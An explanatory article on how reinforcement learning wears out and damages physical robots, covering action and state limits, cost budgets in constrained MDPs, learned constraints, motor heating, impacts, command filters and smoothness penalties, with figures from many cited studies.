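# Learned and hand-written constraints in reinforcement learning on physical robots: wear, damage and hazards

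## What is a constraint when a robot learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a method for training a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers use it for robots that walk, grasp or fly, mostly where they know what the robot should achieve but cannot write down the movements. On a physical robot, errors can cause damage or injury. Achiam, Held and colleagues give an example in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) of an industrial arm that could damage itself, the plant around it or people working nearby while learning to assemble a product.

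A constraint is a condition that the robot's behaviour must meet, no matter how much reward the robot could earn by breaking it. Engineers write some constraints down before training starts, and the robot learns others, wholly or partly, from data.

### A small robot that learns to walk

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.2-kilogram, four-legged robot with two motors in each leg, which they built for researchers who normally work in simulation. In one of their set-ups, a computer reads the robot's sensors about eight times a second and sends back eight numbers, one for each joint. The policy is the learned rule that turns the readings into those numbers. Here it is a neural network, and training means adjusting its weights.

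The reward is deliberately simple. An overhead camera tracks the robot's position $p_t$, and at each step the robot earns

$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1}) \cdot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the direction in which it ought to be walking. A step the right way earns reward in proportion to its length, and a step backwards loses as much. When the robot leaves a circle 30 centimetres in radius, the direction flips back towards the centre, so nobody has to carry the robot back to the start. The formula contains no term for the gears, the feet or the temperature of the motors.

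An untrained policy has not yet learned which commands produce walking, so the robot has to explore by trying commands whose results are not yet known. Lupu and colleagues' neural-network algorithm began with about four minutes of purely random commands. They had shortened this phase from the default, partly because random actions could damage the robot. They also tried a much simpler algorithm, which chose among eight ready-made leg movements and picked at random about a quarter of the time. The robot was walking after about an hour with either algorithm.

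An engineer can only check a limit on something that the robot measures or can estimate, and a robot's sensors measure only part of its state. The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings needed to predict what happens next. The observation is the part that the sensors report, usually with noise and delay. The Open Ant's observation has 24 numbers, which cover joint angles and speeds, the rotation and acceleration of the body, and the heading relative to the goal. It leaves out the forces on the feet, which are easy to get from a simulator but difficult to measure on hardware, and the friction of the floor, which changed during training because the feet ground dust off the wooden board. Cheaper robots sense even less. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes a 300-dollar quadruped whose motors report only their position, with a transport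 delay of 76 milliseconds. A common remedy, according to the survey by Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, is to give the policy a short history of past readings.

Training can take place in simulation, on the robot, or first in one and then in the other. Most work on walking robots starts in simulation because the algorithms need enormous numbers of attempts and a simulated fall does no damage. Ha and colleagues report that one simulator yields nearly a million steps of experience per second. However, the policy learns the simulator's physics, which can differ from the real robot's. Lupu and colleagues took ten policies trained in simulation and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All of them walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation came sixth on hardware. Some earlier policies did worse.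 They slid the simulated robot forward by jittering its feet very fast, which did not work on the real machine. This is bang-bang control, in which commands switch rapidly between the largest and smallest allowed values. Similarly, a policy that meets a constraint with simulated gears and floors may not meet it with real ones.

### What a command is

A motor moves a joint by applying torque, that is, turning force. Some policies command the torque directly. Most learned walking policies instead output a position setpoint, a target angle for each joint, and leave the torque to a low-level controller, a short fixed formula that runs much faster than the policy:

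$$\tau = k_p\,(a - \theta) - k_d\,\dot\theta.$$

Here $a$ is the setpoint, $\theta$ the joint's measured angle and $\dot\theta$ its speed. The joint behaves as if a spring of stiffness $k_p$ pulled it towards the setpoint while a damper of strength $k_d$ resisted fast movement. Ha and colleagues give typical rates of 50 setpoints and 1,000 torque updates per second. A policy that outputs torque directly has to run at roughly the higher rate. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to replace a light bulb, uses setpoints for all 53 joints and clips the resulting torque at each joint's limit.

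Ha and colleagues point out that the joint never reaches its setpoint during the motion, and that the policy uses the gap between the setpoint and the joint's angle to produce force. For one of the Open Ant's motor types, Lupu and colleagues measured a stiffness of about 18.6 newton-metres per radian. The motor's maximum torque is 4.1 newton-metres, so, ignoring the damping term, a setpoint 13 degrees from the joint's current angle already calls for full torque. The same setpoint can therefore produce a gentle push or full force, depending on where the leg is.

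### Wear and hazardous events

Wear builds up slowly over many steps and depends on the whole history of loads, while a hazardous event, such as a fall, collision, breakage or injury, happens at a particular moment. The Open Ant robot had both problems. Repeated impacts wore holes in its feet until the team fitted rubbery socks, and plastic gears wore down in the cheaper version of the robot. A leg also broke during an experiment.

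The boundary between wear and damage is not sharp. Wear can end in breakage, as it did when accumulated stress cracked the housing of one leg. That leg was missing a screw, which may have shifted the load onto the wrong part. Heat is also hard to classify, because it builds up like wear but goes away when the motor rests. In a stress test with stalled joints, one of the cheaper motors reached its 72-degree cut-off and shut down after about half an hour. The distinction is still useful, because a rule applied to one moment at a time suits collisions well but is poorly suited to gear wear.

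### Three forms of constraint

An action limit is a bound on the commands that the policy may send:

$$a_t \in A_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

Lupu and colleagues limited the neural-network policy's knee setpoints to a 20-degree range and its hip setpoints to a 45-degree range. An action limit is the easiest constraint to enforce, because the computer can clip each command before sending it to the motor.

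A state limit bounds measured quantities such as joint angle, speed or position:

$$s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) names limits on joint velocity and acceleration as typical of robots. Such limits are harder to enforce because the robot chooses only its command, and physics determines the state that follows. Researchers also use the term "state constraint" loosely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), which covers seven ways to write a safety constraint, uses the term for a softer rule that caps the expected number of visits to unsafe states. It separately lists the strict rule, which must hold at every step with probability one.

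The remaining form is a budget on accumulated cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The cost $c$ is a number, separate from the reward, that records harm or a proxy for it at each step. It could be the force of an impact, or 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise. The budget is $d$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many runs, because the same policy produces a different run each time. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and eight steps a second, a cost one minute ahead counts for less than one percent of its value. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also gives a version without discounting, which bounds the average cost per step.

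The standard mathematical model of a robot choosing actions and collecting reward is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep every expected cost within its limit. Achiam and colleagues take this formulation from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and it has become the usual starting point for reinforcement learning under constraints.

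The alternative to a constraint is to subtract the cost from the reward and maximise $r - \alpha c$. The engineer then has to pick $\alpha$, which sets an exchange rate between, for example, centimetres walked and stress on a gearbox. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, found this hard to do well, and argue that people find it easier to state a bound, such as a minimum speed or a maximum energy use. (In their own experiments they put the bound on task reward and minimised the cost.) An engineer who sets a budget must still judge how much harm is acceptable, but can do so in the units used to measure the harm.

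The budget limits the average cost over many runs, so a single run can exceed it. Suppose the cost is 1 when a leg breaks, with no discounting, and the budget is 0.01. A policy that breaks a leg in one run out of a hundred complies. That may be reasonable for a robot with 3D-printed legs, which Lupu and colleagues repaired within ten minutes. For heavier machines, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a relevant objection that safety in expectation is insufficient where even one collision can be catastrophic. Averaging also happens within a run. Bohez and colleagues note that a robot can satisfy a minimum average speed while its speed fluctuates above and below the minimum.

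A well-chosen cost narrows this gap. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a run with $T+1$ time steps and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. It assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each step in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each step in a safe one. The total cost of a run is then the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of having any unsafe step. With discounting, the bound holds only approximately. A policy that fails very rarely, but then stays in the unsafe state for a long time, can also violate this constraint even though its failure probability is below $\delta$. Because $\delta$ is not zero, the constraint limits how often the robot fails but does not rule out failure.

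### Three things that "learning a constraint" can mean

All three formulas can be used only if somebody can fill them in. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish explicit constraints, which have a formula that a computer can check, from implicit ones, where the system is too complicated for an accurate formula and the check has to be learned. Learning can enter in more than one place, though, and the phrase "learned constraint" does not specify where.

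Learning a constraint can mean learning to satisfy a limit that an engineer has set. The engineer writes a cost function and a budget, which stay fixed while the robot learns a policy that earns reward within that budget. Many algorithms do this with a multiplier, a weight on the constraint that rises while the policy violates it and falls while the policy meets it.

Learning a constraint can also mean learning to predict what leads to a violation. An engineer can usually define a failure, such as a humanoid lying on the floor, but not list the postures and speeds that will lead to a fall. The robot learns these from experience, often by training a safety critic, a function that predicts how likely or how near a failure is from a given state and action. These predictions can feed a safety filter, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes as a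 process that monitors proposed actions and changes them when necessary, before the robot enters a situation it may not be able to escape.

Learning a constraint can also mean learning what the limit is. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that should avoid any terrain that would flip it over, a rule that is easy to state but very hard to write as a function of what the vehicle senses. One approach is to infer the constraint from expert demonstrations, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews. The reasoning is that an expert who passes up a route that would have earned more reward was probably obeying a constraint. Another approach, used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*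 (2026), is to learn the cost from preferences and then solve the usual CMDP with the learned cost in place of the true one.

Learned constraints may work for one of these and fail for another. A robot can stay within its cost budget and still ruin its gearbox if the cost measures the wrong quantity. A correct definition of failure does little to protect a robot that cannot predict when it is about to fail.

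The meanings are also easy to confuse in practice, as Qadri and colleagues showed. In their example, an expert drives a car through a forest without hitting the trees, and an algorithm infers the constraint from the drives. They proved that an idealised version of the method recovers more than the positions of the trees. It recovers all the states from which this particular car can no longer avoid a tree, including those in which it has already hit one. The expert never enters any of these states, so the demonstrations provide no way to distinguish a collision from a state that makes one unavoidable. If the car were given better brakes, the learned constraint would be out of date even though the trees had not moved.

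## How does reinforcement learning wear out and break robots?

A reward like the Open Ant's is the same for two gaits that cover the same distance, even if one of them ruins the gears. Random exploration adds to the strain, and robots often settle on the most forceful commands available.

### Random exploration

When commands are continuous numbers, such as joint angles, a policy usually outputs a mean and a spread for each joint. The computer then draws the command at random from a bell curve, or Gaussian, with that mean and spread. It draws again at every step, so one command may be for a bent knee and the next, a fraction of a second later, for a straight one.

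A rough calculation for the Open Ant gives the size of the jolts. The neural-network algorithm began with 2,000 random commands, with knee setpoints limited to a 20-degree range. Two setpoints picked evenly from that range differ by a third of it on average, or about 7 degrees. If the knee has reached one setpoint when the next arrives, the motor stiffness that Lupu and colleagues measured implies a pull of about half the maximum torque. These pulls come about eight times a second, often reversing direction. Without the limit, setpoints would span the knee's full 140 degrees, the average jump would be 47 degrees, and most steps would call for full torque.

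Random commands can also make a robot hit itself or its surroundings. Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), who introduced two low-cost robots for reinforcement learning in *ROBEL*, say such collisions can cause wear and permanent damage.

### Why extreme commands pay

The jerking often continues after the policy has learned its task and the spread has shrunk, because the policy that earns the most reward can itself be jerky. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explained this in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result from control theory.

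Suppose that a single command $a$, between −1 and 1, moves the state according to

$$\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a.$$

Here $f$ describes what happens without a command, and $g$ describes how strongly the command acts. The robot collects reward $r(s)$ and pays a charge $e(a)$ for effort. According to the principle, the best command at each moment maximises

$$H = r(s) - e(a) + p^{\top}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big),$$

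where $p$ measures how much future reward would rise if the state shifted slightly. Only two terms contain $a$, so the best command maximises $\sigma a - e(a)$, with $\sigma = p^{\top} g(s)$. The number $\sigma$ is the benefit of pushing slightly harder.

If effort carries no penalty, only $\sigma a$ remains. This is a straight line in $a$, so it is highest at one of its ends. The best command is 1 when $\sigma$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, and it jumps between the two whenever $\sigma$ changes sign, which is called bang-bang control. When $\sigma$ is exactly zero, all commands are equally good.

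Penalizing effort changes the best command in a way that depends on the penalty's form. With $e(a) = |a|$, the best command is zero while $\sigma$ lies between −1 and 1, and at one of its limits otherwise. With $e(a) = a^2$, the best command is $\sigma/2$ while $\sigma$ lies between −2 and 2, so moderate commands can be optimal. All this assumes that the state's rate of change varies linearly with the command. Joint acceleration varies linearly with motor torque, and also with a position setpoint until the motor reaches its maximum torque.

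Seyde and colleagues then tested how much performance a robot loses if it can use only extreme commands. In four learning algorithms, they replaced the Gaussian with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin toss between the smallest and largest command for each joint. On simulated tasks that included a running quadruped and a walking humanoid, the Bernoulli policies generally did about as well as the Gaussian ones. On several tasks, the Gaussian policies also moved toward the extremes, although they could choose any command. In one task that did penalize effort, swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it, the Gaussian policy used extreme commands for the swing and near-zero commands for the balancing, much as the theory predicts.

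These robots existed only in simulation, where gears do not wear. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's dynamics smooth out the jumps in its commands, which would explain why such policies can walk. On a real robot, each reversal still makes the gear teeth cross the small gap between them and strike the opposite face. Penalizing effort reduces the switching, but it can also discourage exploration so much that the robot never finds the reward.

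### Impacts, falls and collisions

A walking robot's feet hit the floor with every step. Ahn and colleagues attribute the loose screws on their robots to vibration from repeated impacts. Lupu and colleagues traced brief communication failures on the Open Ant to a power plug that probably lost contact when the robot shook.

Drop tests show how such damage accumulates. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly dropped a humanoid robot's joints from one metre. Unprotected joints failed after about twenty drops, with deformed structures or jammed gears. The twentieth drop was no harder than the first, so a limit on impact force that allowed the first would have allowed them all.

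Whole-body falls put much larger loads on particular parts. The same team simulated 1,300 humanoid falls that began with a push, a power cut, an obstacle or a slip. The impacts were concentrated on the outer limbs, hips and torso, and robots damaged in long tests had broken in similar places. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned system that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable, then moves the robot to spread the impact over more time and more of its body. On a full-size humanoid, it reduced peak contact force by 68.3% and peak joint torque by 78.4% compared with unprotected falls.

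Collisions can also destroy whatever the robot is working on. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) had robot arms learn 22 insertion tasks, such as pushing plugs into sockets and keys into locks. The worst damage recorded came from policies that commanded forces directly, over a scaled range. One learning algorithm damaged 26 parts and another 31, in about 33,000 attempts each. Scaling the range had raised the average success rate from 7.5% to 27%, but it had also increased the damage. The next version broke so many parts that Voigt and Haddadin did not run it on the full set of tasks. A controller with a hand-designed structure that limits contact forces, whatever parameters the robot learns, solved all 22 tasks and caused only normal wear.

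### Heat

A motor can also overheat without hitting anything. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, explain that the main source of heat grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque produces four times the heat. The torque's direction makes no difference, so a torque that alternates between full forwards and full backwards heats the motor as much as a constant full push, even though it averages zero. Because of the square, sharing the load reduces heat. Two identical motors that each supply half of a torque together produce half the heat of one motor that supplies it all.

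Walking robots often distribute load poorly among their motors. The Go2, a commercial quadruped, shuts down when any one of its twelve joint motors reaches about 86 degrees. Carrying five kilograms under a policy trained without regard to heat, the robot reached that temperature after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres. Ségas and colleagues trained another policy to keep down the temperatures at which the hottest motors would eventually settle. With that policy, the robot walked for 174 minutes in a slightly warmer room, until its battery was empty.

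Ordinary training misses this problem because each simulated run is too short for the motors to heat up much. An extra 10 watts of heating would eventually make a motor about 20 degrees hotter, but it raises the temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds. A gait that will overheat the robot therefore looks almost the same as one that will not during a run of a few seconds. The automatic shutdown protects the motor, but *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) warns that sustained overheating can damage hardware.

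A robot can run cooler under a learned policy than under its manufacturer's controller. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot overheated at 84 degrees after 34 minutes with the manufacturer's controller. With a learned policy on the same course, its temperature levelled off at around 60 degrees.

A robot's motors can also be too weak for its weight. Lupu and colleagues calculated the torque that an Open Ant knee needs when two bent legs carry the robot. The standard version needs 0.66 newton-metres, within its motor's nominal 0.82. The cheaper version needs 0.54, about twice its motor's nominal 0.28, so the motor is overloaded even before the robot starts to explore. In an hour-long stress test, heat sinks kept the standard motors below their 80-degree cut-off but hardly helped the cheaper ones, probably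 because plastic housings trap the heat.

### What broke on two research robots

The Open Ant learned to walk in about an hour, but only after its designers had worked through a series of failures.

| What failed on the Open Ant | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Feet worn through | Repeated impacts | Rubbery socks |
| Hip cover fractured | Stress from walking | Stronger joint between parts |
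| Leg shell damaged | A person overloading the leg by hand | Internal ribs |
| Leg housing cracked | Accumulated stress | Stronger joint between parts |
| Plastic gears worn | Use, in the cheaper version | Metal gears in the standard version |
| Outer shell cracked | Not stated | Tighter screws |
| Leg broken during training | Possibly a missing screw | Ten-minute repair |
| Power plug losing contact | Vibration | Direct connection to the board |

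Some of these failures had little to do with learning. A person overloaded one leg, and excess glue had contaminated the motor whose gears wore down. Lupu and colleagues do not compare the robot with one that walked for the same number of hours under a conventional controller, so we cannot tell from the list how much of the wear came from exploration.

*ROBEL* gives a longer record of breakage. Its two robots are a three-fingered hand with nine motors and a quadruped with twelve. Over twelve months, Ahn and colleagues logged about 14,000 hours of training at two sites and broke 29 of the 190 motors they bought, or roughly one for every 480 hours of training. The rates were similar at the two sites, with 19 motors broken in 9,000 hours at one and 10 in 5,000 hours at the other. These figures are approximate and include the months when the robots were still under development. Ahn and colleagues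 describe the finished design as much more reliable.

They also counted how often the robots exceeded limits on joint position, speed and current. On a task in which the hand turns an object at a steady speed, policies that succeeded still often exceeded these limits, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

### Policies trained in simulation

Training in simulation spares the robot the early falls and random commands, but the finished policy can still overheat it. The Go2 that overheated after 19 minutes was running a policy trained in simulation. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a quadruped carrying a three-kilogram load stopped after seven minutes because one knee motor had overheated. With a policy trained with a reward for keeping the motors cool, the robot walked for more than 26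 minutes, until the battery ran out.

Mechanical parts can fail as well. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained their policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a hand that moves its fingers with tendons, and some of its components broke over time. A larger wrist pulley more than tripled the life of one tendon, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. The team also manually set each motor's maximum torque to the lowest value that still let the hand reach its commanded positions reliably. These manual limits prevented breakage better than the team's automated methods.

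Simulators usually don't model tendon fatigue or motor temperature. Unless someone adds them, the policy can move in ways that would wear out a real tendon or overheat a real motor without losing any reward in training.

### How wear changes the learning problem

If a robot's sensors do not measure its wear, the worn robot no longer fits the model of a Markov decision process, because the same readings and the same command now produce a different movement. The Open Ant's feet and floor changed during training. Its neural-network algorithm learned from a memory that could hold a million past steps, but an 80-minute trial produced only about 40,000. The memory never filled, so the algorithm kept learning from steps that the robot had taken when its feet were less worn and the floor was cleaner.

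Objects wear too. Voigt and Haddadin describe wear as a slow process that changes shapes and surfaces, and therefore friction and fit. They suspect it explains some of the variation between their runs.

A weakened motor causes a more direct mismatch. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives each joint a health value $h$ between 0 and 1 and lets it carry out only $h \cdot a$ of the command $a$. In simulation on flat ground, with some joints weakened, an ordinary policy for the two-legged robot Cassie scored 14.9. Training with weakened joints raised the score only to 16.9. A policy that also estimated the health of each joint from its last ten steps scored 52.1. The policy apparently needed an estimate of which joints were weak, in addition to training with weakened joints. The model covers only loss of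 strength and not other effects of wear, such as looser gears.

The effect of wear is difficult to isolate on real robots. When Akkaya and colleagues reran an old block-turning policy on their robot hand, it averaged 4 successful turns in a row, down from 18.8. However, they had since modified the hand, so the drop is evidence that policies are sensitive to hardware changes but provides little evidence about wear itself. In *Physical Atari*, Sutton and Carmack (2026) likewise found that small differences between conditions during learning and during later use could significantly degrade a policy.

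A robot that keeps learning can sometimes compensate for the damage. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), researchers buckled or broke half of a soft robot's actuators midway through training, in some cases with a bolt cutter. The robot ended up balancing almost as well as an undamaged one. However, this doesn't prevent further breakage, and a robot that shifts work onto its healthy joints will wear them out faster.

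### Sturdier hardware

Better mechanical design can remove some of these problems without any constraint on the policy. Lupu and colleagues gave the Open Ant large motors for its size and shaped its joints so that its legs cannot hit each other. It can also walk on its back if its knees can move through their full range, so flipping over doesn't have to end a training run. Sutton and Carmack built a robot that plays video games by moving a joystick. It has bearings at every moving part and learned non-stop for weeks without a mechanical failure. Moving a joystick is a gentle task, though, with no falls and little to collide with.

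Robot hands have improved as well. In *Aero Hand Open*, Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) opened and closed a $314 hand more than 400,000 times, over 90 hours of motion, without a cable failure. The motors can pull with about 66 newtons, while the cables can withstand about 680. But the test repeated one regular movement, which puts much less stress on a mechanism than random exploration does.

Stronger robots can cost more to build; parts for the standard Open Ant cost about 2,200 dollars, compared with about 500 for the cheaper version. On a large robot, thicker and stronger parts also add mass, which makes every fall more violent and puts more load on the motors. The team that dropped the humanoid joints therefore padded them with a soft material that stiffens on impact. Padded joints still worked after more than forty drops, and a padded 42-kilogram humanoid survived falls from three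 metres.

Another approach is to let a part give way harmlessly. In *ORCA*, Christoph, Eberlein and colleagues (2025) describe a robot hand whose joints pop out of their sockets under excessive force and can be pushed back in by hand. The robot hand ran for more than 10,000 cycles, or about 20 hours, without what they count as a hardware failure. Its touch sensors were less durable. The thin wires to three fingertips snapped after 4,500 to 7,000 grasps, and the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded even sooner. A fingertip in good condition could detect 0.05 newtons, but one with worn skin detected nothing below 6.38 newtons.

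## Why is it not enough to limit the robot's commands?

Besides building a sturdier robot, an engineer can limit the commands that reach its motors. Limiting them is easy and prevents some kinds of damage, but it did not protect the knees of a soccer-playing robot at Google DeepMind.

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real humanoid 51 centimetres tall. The policy sent a setpoint for each of 20 joints, 40 times a second. Software clipped every setpoint to a range that the team had chosen by hand, mainly to keep the limbs from hitting each other. The clipped setpoint $a_t$ then passed through a filter,

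$$u_t = 0.8\,u_{t-1} + 0.2\,a_t,$$

so the value that reached the motor, $u_t$, moved only a fifth of the way towards the latest setpoint at each step.

The knee gears broke even with limits on the robot's commands, because fast gaits and hard kicks made the feet strike the ground or the ball, and the impacts overloaded the knees. The team kept the limits and added a penalty to the training reward. The physics simulator calculates constraint forces, such as those from contact with the floor. The penalty added up, over time, the torque peaks above 5 newton-metres that these forces caused at the knees. The simulated motor could produce at most 4.1 newton-metres, so it could not reach the threshold by itself.

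After this change, the policies rarely broke knee gears. The effect of the penalty alone is uncertain, because Haarnoja and colleagues give no breakage counts and also rewarded the robot for staying upright and fitted it with bumpers. The hip joints still worked loose, and the robots needed regular maintenance.

### Two illustrations

The numbers in these two illustrations are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements.

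The first illustration concerns a jump between setpoints. Suppose that a joint's low-level controller has a stiffness of 50 newton-metres per radian, and that the action limit permits any setpoint from 0 to 1 radian. The joint is at rest at 0 when the policy sends a setpoint of 1. Ignoring damping, the controller calls for

$$\tau = 50 \times (1 - 0) = 50 \text{ N m}.$$

Both setpoints are within the limit. The limit restricts where the joint may go, but not how hard the motor pushes to get it there, so the gears have to take whatever torque the motor can deliver.

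The soccer robot's filter only partly softened such jumps. After a jump of 1 radian, the first filtered step was still 0.2 radians. The simulated motors had a stiffness of 21.1 newton-metres per radian, so this step required a torque of 4.2 newton-metres, slightly more than the motor's maximum.

The second illustration concerns an impact. A foot with a mass of 0.2 kilograms hits the floor at 2 metres per second and stops within 5 milliseconds. The average force is

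$$F = \frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t} = \frac{0.2 \times 2}{0.005} = 80 \text{ N}.$$

If this force acts 0.15 metres from the knee's axis, the torque on the knee averages 12 newton-metres. The peak is higher, and this calculation leaves out the extra load on the gears from slowing down the motor's rotor.

The formula does not include the command at the moment of impact. Earlier commands gave the foot its speed, and the policy can do very little once the foot touches the floor. At 40 commands a second, the policy sends one every 25 milliseconds, and the impact is over within 5 milliseconds.

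Falls can also load a joint far beyond what its motor could produce. In *SafeFall*'s simulated falls, the peak torque at a joint reached 2.47 times its designed capacity, even with a protective policy softening the fall. This might not break the robot, since joints often withstand brief peaks of three to five times their rated torque, but a limit on the commanded torque would not have capped the load.

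### Why not a much lower limit?

In the second illustration, torque is proportional to landing speed, so keeping the average torque below 5 newton-metres requires the foot to land at less than about 0.83 metres per second. A fixed limit on the commands that guaranteed this would also slow the leg in mid-air, during a kick, and when the robot has to move a foot quickly to avoid falling. Because the same short burst of torque can save the robot in one situation and damage it in another, the correction has to depend on the robot's state.

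Haarnoja and colleagues chose to leave the joint ranges wide enough for fast movements, although they knew that some self-collisions would remain. The robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the scripted controller supplied with it, and got up from the floor in 63% less time.

A general preference for gentle commands can also make a robot less successful at its task. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid to imitate recorded human movements. They removed the penalties on effort and on rapid command changes, but kept those for exceeding joint, speed and torque limits. The success rate rose from 91.8% to 95.3% on difficult movements not seen in training, and from 96.4% to 98.8% on fast training movements, such as running and jumping.

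The penalties had therefore been keeping the robot from movements it could physically perform, but also suppressing jitter. Without them, the average squared change between successive commands rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and Jiang and colleagues considered the policy unsuitable for a real robot.

### Filters and rate limits

A low-pass filter, such as the one on the soccer robot, lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. This can be enough to protect equipment. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a cart that swings up a pole and balances it. The researchers filtered the policy's output to smooth out bang-bang control and found the filter critical for protecting their laboratory equipment.

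Filtering commands delays them. The soccer robot's filter takes ten steps, or a quarter of a second, to complete 89% of a sudden change. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) reports a larger delay in a steering task, where an ordinary filter strong enough to reduce jitter as much as the paper's own method lagged by about 0.84 seconds. The paper's method avoids most of this lag by smoothing recorded commands afterwards, using values from before and after each moment, and training a second network to reproduce the smoothed commands.

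The delay from filtering matters most when something unexpected happens. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) notes that filtering makes simulated characters much less responsive to disturbances. Filtering also changes how the robot responds to its policy, so the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to use an equivalent filter in simulation.

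A rate limit instead caps how far the setpoint can move per step. In the first illustration, a limit of 0.1 radians per step would reduce the initial torque demand from 50 newton-metres to 5. This works as long as the joint keeps up with its setpoint. If an obstacle blocks the joint, the setpoint keeps moving away from the joint's actual angle, and after ten steps the controller again demands 50 newton-metres. A filter has the same weakness. Limiting the gap between the setpoint and the measured angle would solve this, but it amounts to a torque limit, which can prevent the bursts of torque that the task needs.

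### Training the policy to be smooth

Training can also discourage abrupt commands, so that the finished policy needs less filtering. The simplest version subtracts $w\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ from the reward at each step, where the weight $w$ sets the penalty for a sudden change. Xie and colleagues tried three weights on a simulated humanoid that imitated human movements. They measured how much of the command signal's energy lay above 10 hertz, roughly the fastest rate at which people can control their movements.

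| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Change penalty, $w = 0.01$ | 9.2% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| Change penalty, $w = 0.1$ | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Change penalty, $w = 1$ | 1.5% | Not learned | 0.5% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, linear policy | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

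With the largest penalty weight, the humanoid's walking and footwork were very smooth, but it never learned the backflip. With the smallest weight, its walking was no smoother than without a penalty. An engineer therefore has to tune the weight for each task.

The Jacobian penalty in the last two rows was the team's alternative. The action Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives $\partial a_i/\partial s_j$, which measure how much each command changes when each part of the state changes slightly. Keeping these derivatives small makes the policy less sensitive to small disturbances and sensor noise. Xie and colleagues gave the penalty the same weight in every task. With an ordinary network, training took almost twice as many rounds, and each round took about 1.5 times as long. They avoided most of this extra training time by using a policy whose commands are, at each moment of the movement, a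 linear function of the state.

This penalty does not directly limit how fast the commands change over time. During a backflip, the state changes quickly, so even a policy with small derivatives can produce rapidly changing commands. Xie and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the weaker result on the backflip.

Other penalties also act on the policy network instead of the reward. CAPS, a common one, penalizes differences between the network's outputs at successive moments and in similar states. Grad-CAPS penalizes changes in the rate of change, so a large but steady movement is penalized little. Jiang and colleagues tried both after removing the effort and smoothness penalties from the reward. With Grad-CAPS, the average squared command change fell to 0.56, almost as low as with the original penalties. The success rate on the difficult movements was 93.4%, which kept a little less than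 half of the improvement. CAPS had a similar success rate but left more jitter. The team's final policy still swayed slowly in some movements, and stronger CAPS or Grad-CAPS penalties did not stop this, probably because a slow sway changes little from one step to the next.

Too much smoothing can make a policy fail more often. On a manipulation task in *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a policy trained with a weak CAPS smoothness penalty succeeded in 96.0% of trials, while one trained with a strong penalty succeeded in 73.3%.

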